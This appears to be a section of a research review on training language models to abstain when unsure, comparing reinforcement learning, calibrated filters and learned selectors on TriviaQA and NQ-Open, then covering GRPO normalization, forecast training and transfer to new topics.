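*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compares training a model to abstain with filtering the answers of an unchanged model. All methods start from Qwen3-14B and use short questions from TriviaQA. A right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer scores −t, and an abstention scores 0.

The study trained the model in four ways, with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 in the prompt:

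- comparing replies in groups of four, with one threshold per question
- comparing them in groups of eight, with one threshold per question
- using groups of eight and practising each question at all three thresholds
- doing the same with a reward that always used t = 0.75, whatever the prompt stated

Both filters screened answers from the untrained model. One worked like Moon's external program, using the model's own verdict on each answer and 500 known answers for calibration. The other, the learned selector, was a copy of the model trained on 8,000 graded answers to predict which were right.

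The main test used thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which did not appear in training, and a second dataset, NQ-Open, of questions people typed into Google. The table shows scores per hundred questions, averaged over the two thresholds and, for trained methods, over three training runs.

| Method | TriviaQA score | Answered | Wrong among answers | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt, no training | −14.1 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −27.9 |
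| Trained, groups of four | −0.9 | 27.5% | 28.7% | −3.8 |
| Trained, groups of eight | −0.1 | 31.0% | 25.7% | −3.6 |
| Trained, all three thresholds | 0.9 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −2.3 |
| Trained, fixed reward | −2.7 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −7.7 |
| Calibrated filter | 2.4 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −3.1 |
| Learned selector | 4.2 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −1.2 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

Training improved the model far more than prompting did, but the best of the four versions still scored below the filter on TriviaQA. The selector beat the filter in all three runs, with a lead of 1.8 points (99% interval 1.0 to 2.6). Giving the filter the same 8,000 graded answers didn't improve it, so the selector must have learned to use information in the questions and answers that the original model's own verdict didn't reflect.

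The study also ran every method at six thresholds on 200 questions from each dataset. The next table compares the best trained version with the filters.

| t | TriviaQA: trained | Filter | Selector | NQ-Open: trained | Filter | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3.9 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 0.0 | −7.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.65 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 8.8 | −0.6 | −6.5 | −1.0 |
| 0.75 | −0.8 | 1.9 | 4.7 | −1.8 | −2.9 | −1.0 |
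| 0.85 | −3.3 | 0.1 | 1.5 | −1.8 | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| 0.90 | −3.7 | 0.0 | 0.9 | −2.0 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| 0.95 | −4.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −2.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

On TriviaQA, the trained model didn't beat the calibrated filter at any threshold. On NQ-Open, it beat the filter at 0.60, 0.65 and 0.75 by losing fewer points, but it never scored above 0. Where the filter scored 0 at high thresholds, it had answered nothing. In the main TriviaQA test at t = 0.85, the filter released only 2 of 2,000 answers, while the selector released 21%, of which 89% were right.

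These results don't rule out reinforcement learning as a way to teach abstention. Each trained version practised on 504 questions, whereas the selector used 2,000, and results varied so much between runs that none of the differences between the four versions was conclusive. The study also counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched one on a list of accepted answers. A review of 150 replies found 40 right answers that this method had marked wrong, and training on such harsh grades teaches a model to abstain too much. However, correcting those marks left the selector's lead on TriviaQA almost unchanged.

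### Making one model follow any threshold

With filters and stated confidence, a program makes the comparison with the threshold t, so the threshold can change without retraining. Teaching the model to make the comparison itself has proved harder. In the October study, raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the best trained version's coverage by only 2.0 percentage points. Coverage fell by 2.2 points in the version whose reward ignored the stated threshold, so the small response probably didn't come from the reward.

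Wu, Liu and colleagues had already encountered this problem in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics, with a random threshold in each prompt and the matching penalty in the reward. The model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and it declined too many questions even at t = 0, where an error carries no penalty. Moon reports that a single model Mohamadi and colleagues trained on many penalties also responded only weakly to them.

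*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure to a step in GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the training method that Wu and colleagues used. After subtracting the average reward, GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group contains six abstentions and two wrong answers.

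| | Abstention, t = 0.5 | Wrong answer, t = 0.5 | Abstention, t = 0.9 | Wrong answer, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | −1 | 0 | −9 |
| Advantage before dividing | 0.25 | −0.75 | 2.25 | −6.75 |
| Advantage after dividing | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.58 | −1.73 |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation erases the difference between a penalty of 1 and a penalty of 9 in every group with only two kinds of outcome, and few groups have all three (right answers, wrong answers and abstentions). Che and colleagues found a related effect in models that rarely answer. If a group has seven abstentions and one answer, the answer's advantage is 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, at any penalty. The model then learns to answer when its chance of being right is above 1/2, even if the developer chose a penalty of 4.5, which should set the threshold at 0.82.

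He and colleagues leave out the division. The largest penalties would then dominate, so during training they gradually shrink the rewards and penalties at high thresholds by a common factor, which doesn't change when answering has a higher expected score than abstaining. They trained Qwen3-4B on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions, with thresholds from 0 to 0.9. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstention rose from about 19% to 49% on average over eight tests, and the accuracy of the answers rose from about 68% to 81%. Both hardly changed in models trained by the older methods.

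This is the clearest sign so far that a single model can learn to respond to a stated threshold, although it doesn't yet meet that threshold, reaching only 81% when the prompt specified 90%. The division also can't fully explain earlier failures. The October study left it out too and still found little response, though it used far fewer questions and a narrower range of thresholds. That study also describes another obstacle, which arises when all eight replies are answers. Changing t then moves every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the average removes the change. A model therefore has to abstain some of the time before it can learn from a threshold.

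### Training on resolved forecasts

Forecasting questions are a large source of late grades. Developers can train on questions that have already resolved, so they don't have to wait for the grades. This carries the same risk of leaked answers as backtesting.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated questions from daily news and trained Qwen3 models on them, using a fixed archive of articles instead of live search. On questions from May to August 2025, their 8-billion-parameter model matched much larger commercial models. They also report that its calibration improved on popular tests unrelated to forecasting.

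*Future-as-Label* (2026) trained a model on resolved outcomes and tested it on 500 artificial questions and 293 from Metaculus. The trained model had better Brier scores on both sets than the untrained model and larger models. So the training carried over to the Metaculus questions, which people had written, although these were still forecasting questions.

In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a Qwen3.5 model learned from about 2,100 questions to search for evidence and make forecasts. It finished just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, with 0.254 against 0.256 on a variant of the Brier score, but that gap is too small to mean much. Training had a clearer effect on the model's calibration error, which fell from 0.099 to 0.065 when the model could see the market price and from 0.170 to 0.103 when it had neither the price nor a search engine. Training also raised the share of questions on which the model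 submitted a forecast. A blank in this setup is a failure to finish the task, so the model learned to abstain less and to express its doubts in the probability it gave.

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) notes that a model trained on tens of thousands of questions from the news hasn't been through an expert tournament or managed real money. It recommends testing such models on questions that were still open during training.

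### New topics and questions with no answer

Abstention learned on one set of questions often carries over to similar ones. Wei and colleagues trained only on CRAG, but the three-way reward also raised Llama's score at L = 1 on HotpotQA from −4.4 to 37.4. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, the score rose from −60.5 to −0.9, though the model would still have done slightly better by always abstaining. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, errors fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. Mohamadi and colleagues report that their training carried over to a medical dataset it had not included.

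The evidence on stated confidence is more mixed. On six datasets outside HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues' model had a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.40 before training and 0.46 after ordinary training on correctness. An average gap of 21 points means that answers given 75% confidence might be right only about half the time. Wu and colleagues used mathematics problems to train a model to state its confidence. Its calibration error on SimpleQA was similar to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it answered far fewer questions correctly.

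*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) found no such transfer in the other direction. Training with a Brier reward on trivia cut calibration error on trivia from 42% to 16%, but the error on GSM8K was 33%, about the same as the untrained model's 32%. A Brier reward evidently doesn't guarantee calibration on a new subject. A reward based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty, brought the GSM8K error down to 3%.

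Questions without an answer remain largely untested. The October study's prompt gave one as an example (which number an unnamed person had privately chosen the day before), but every question in its tests had an answer. Damani and colleagues removed paragraphs needed to answer a question from the text, but a lucky guess still counted as right.

Wei and colleagues come closer with a set of difficult questions that almost no method got right. Their model abstained on 84.5% of them and answered the rest wrongly, while some models trained for accuracy were wrong on nearly all of them. Those questions do have answers, so the result shows that the model could often abstain on questions it couldn't answer, but not that it could identify questions nobody can answer. They also tried giving a full point for abstaining on any question that the original model had failed 256 times in a row. Llama's score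 on CRAG fell from 37.2 to 32.7, which they think happened because the list of failed questions stayed fixed while the model kept learning.

A developer could add unanswerable questions to the training set and mark every answer to them as wrong. Abstaining would then score above the average in any group that also contained an answer. But the grader would need to know in advance that a question has no answer, and the model might learn only to recognise the usual wording of such questions.
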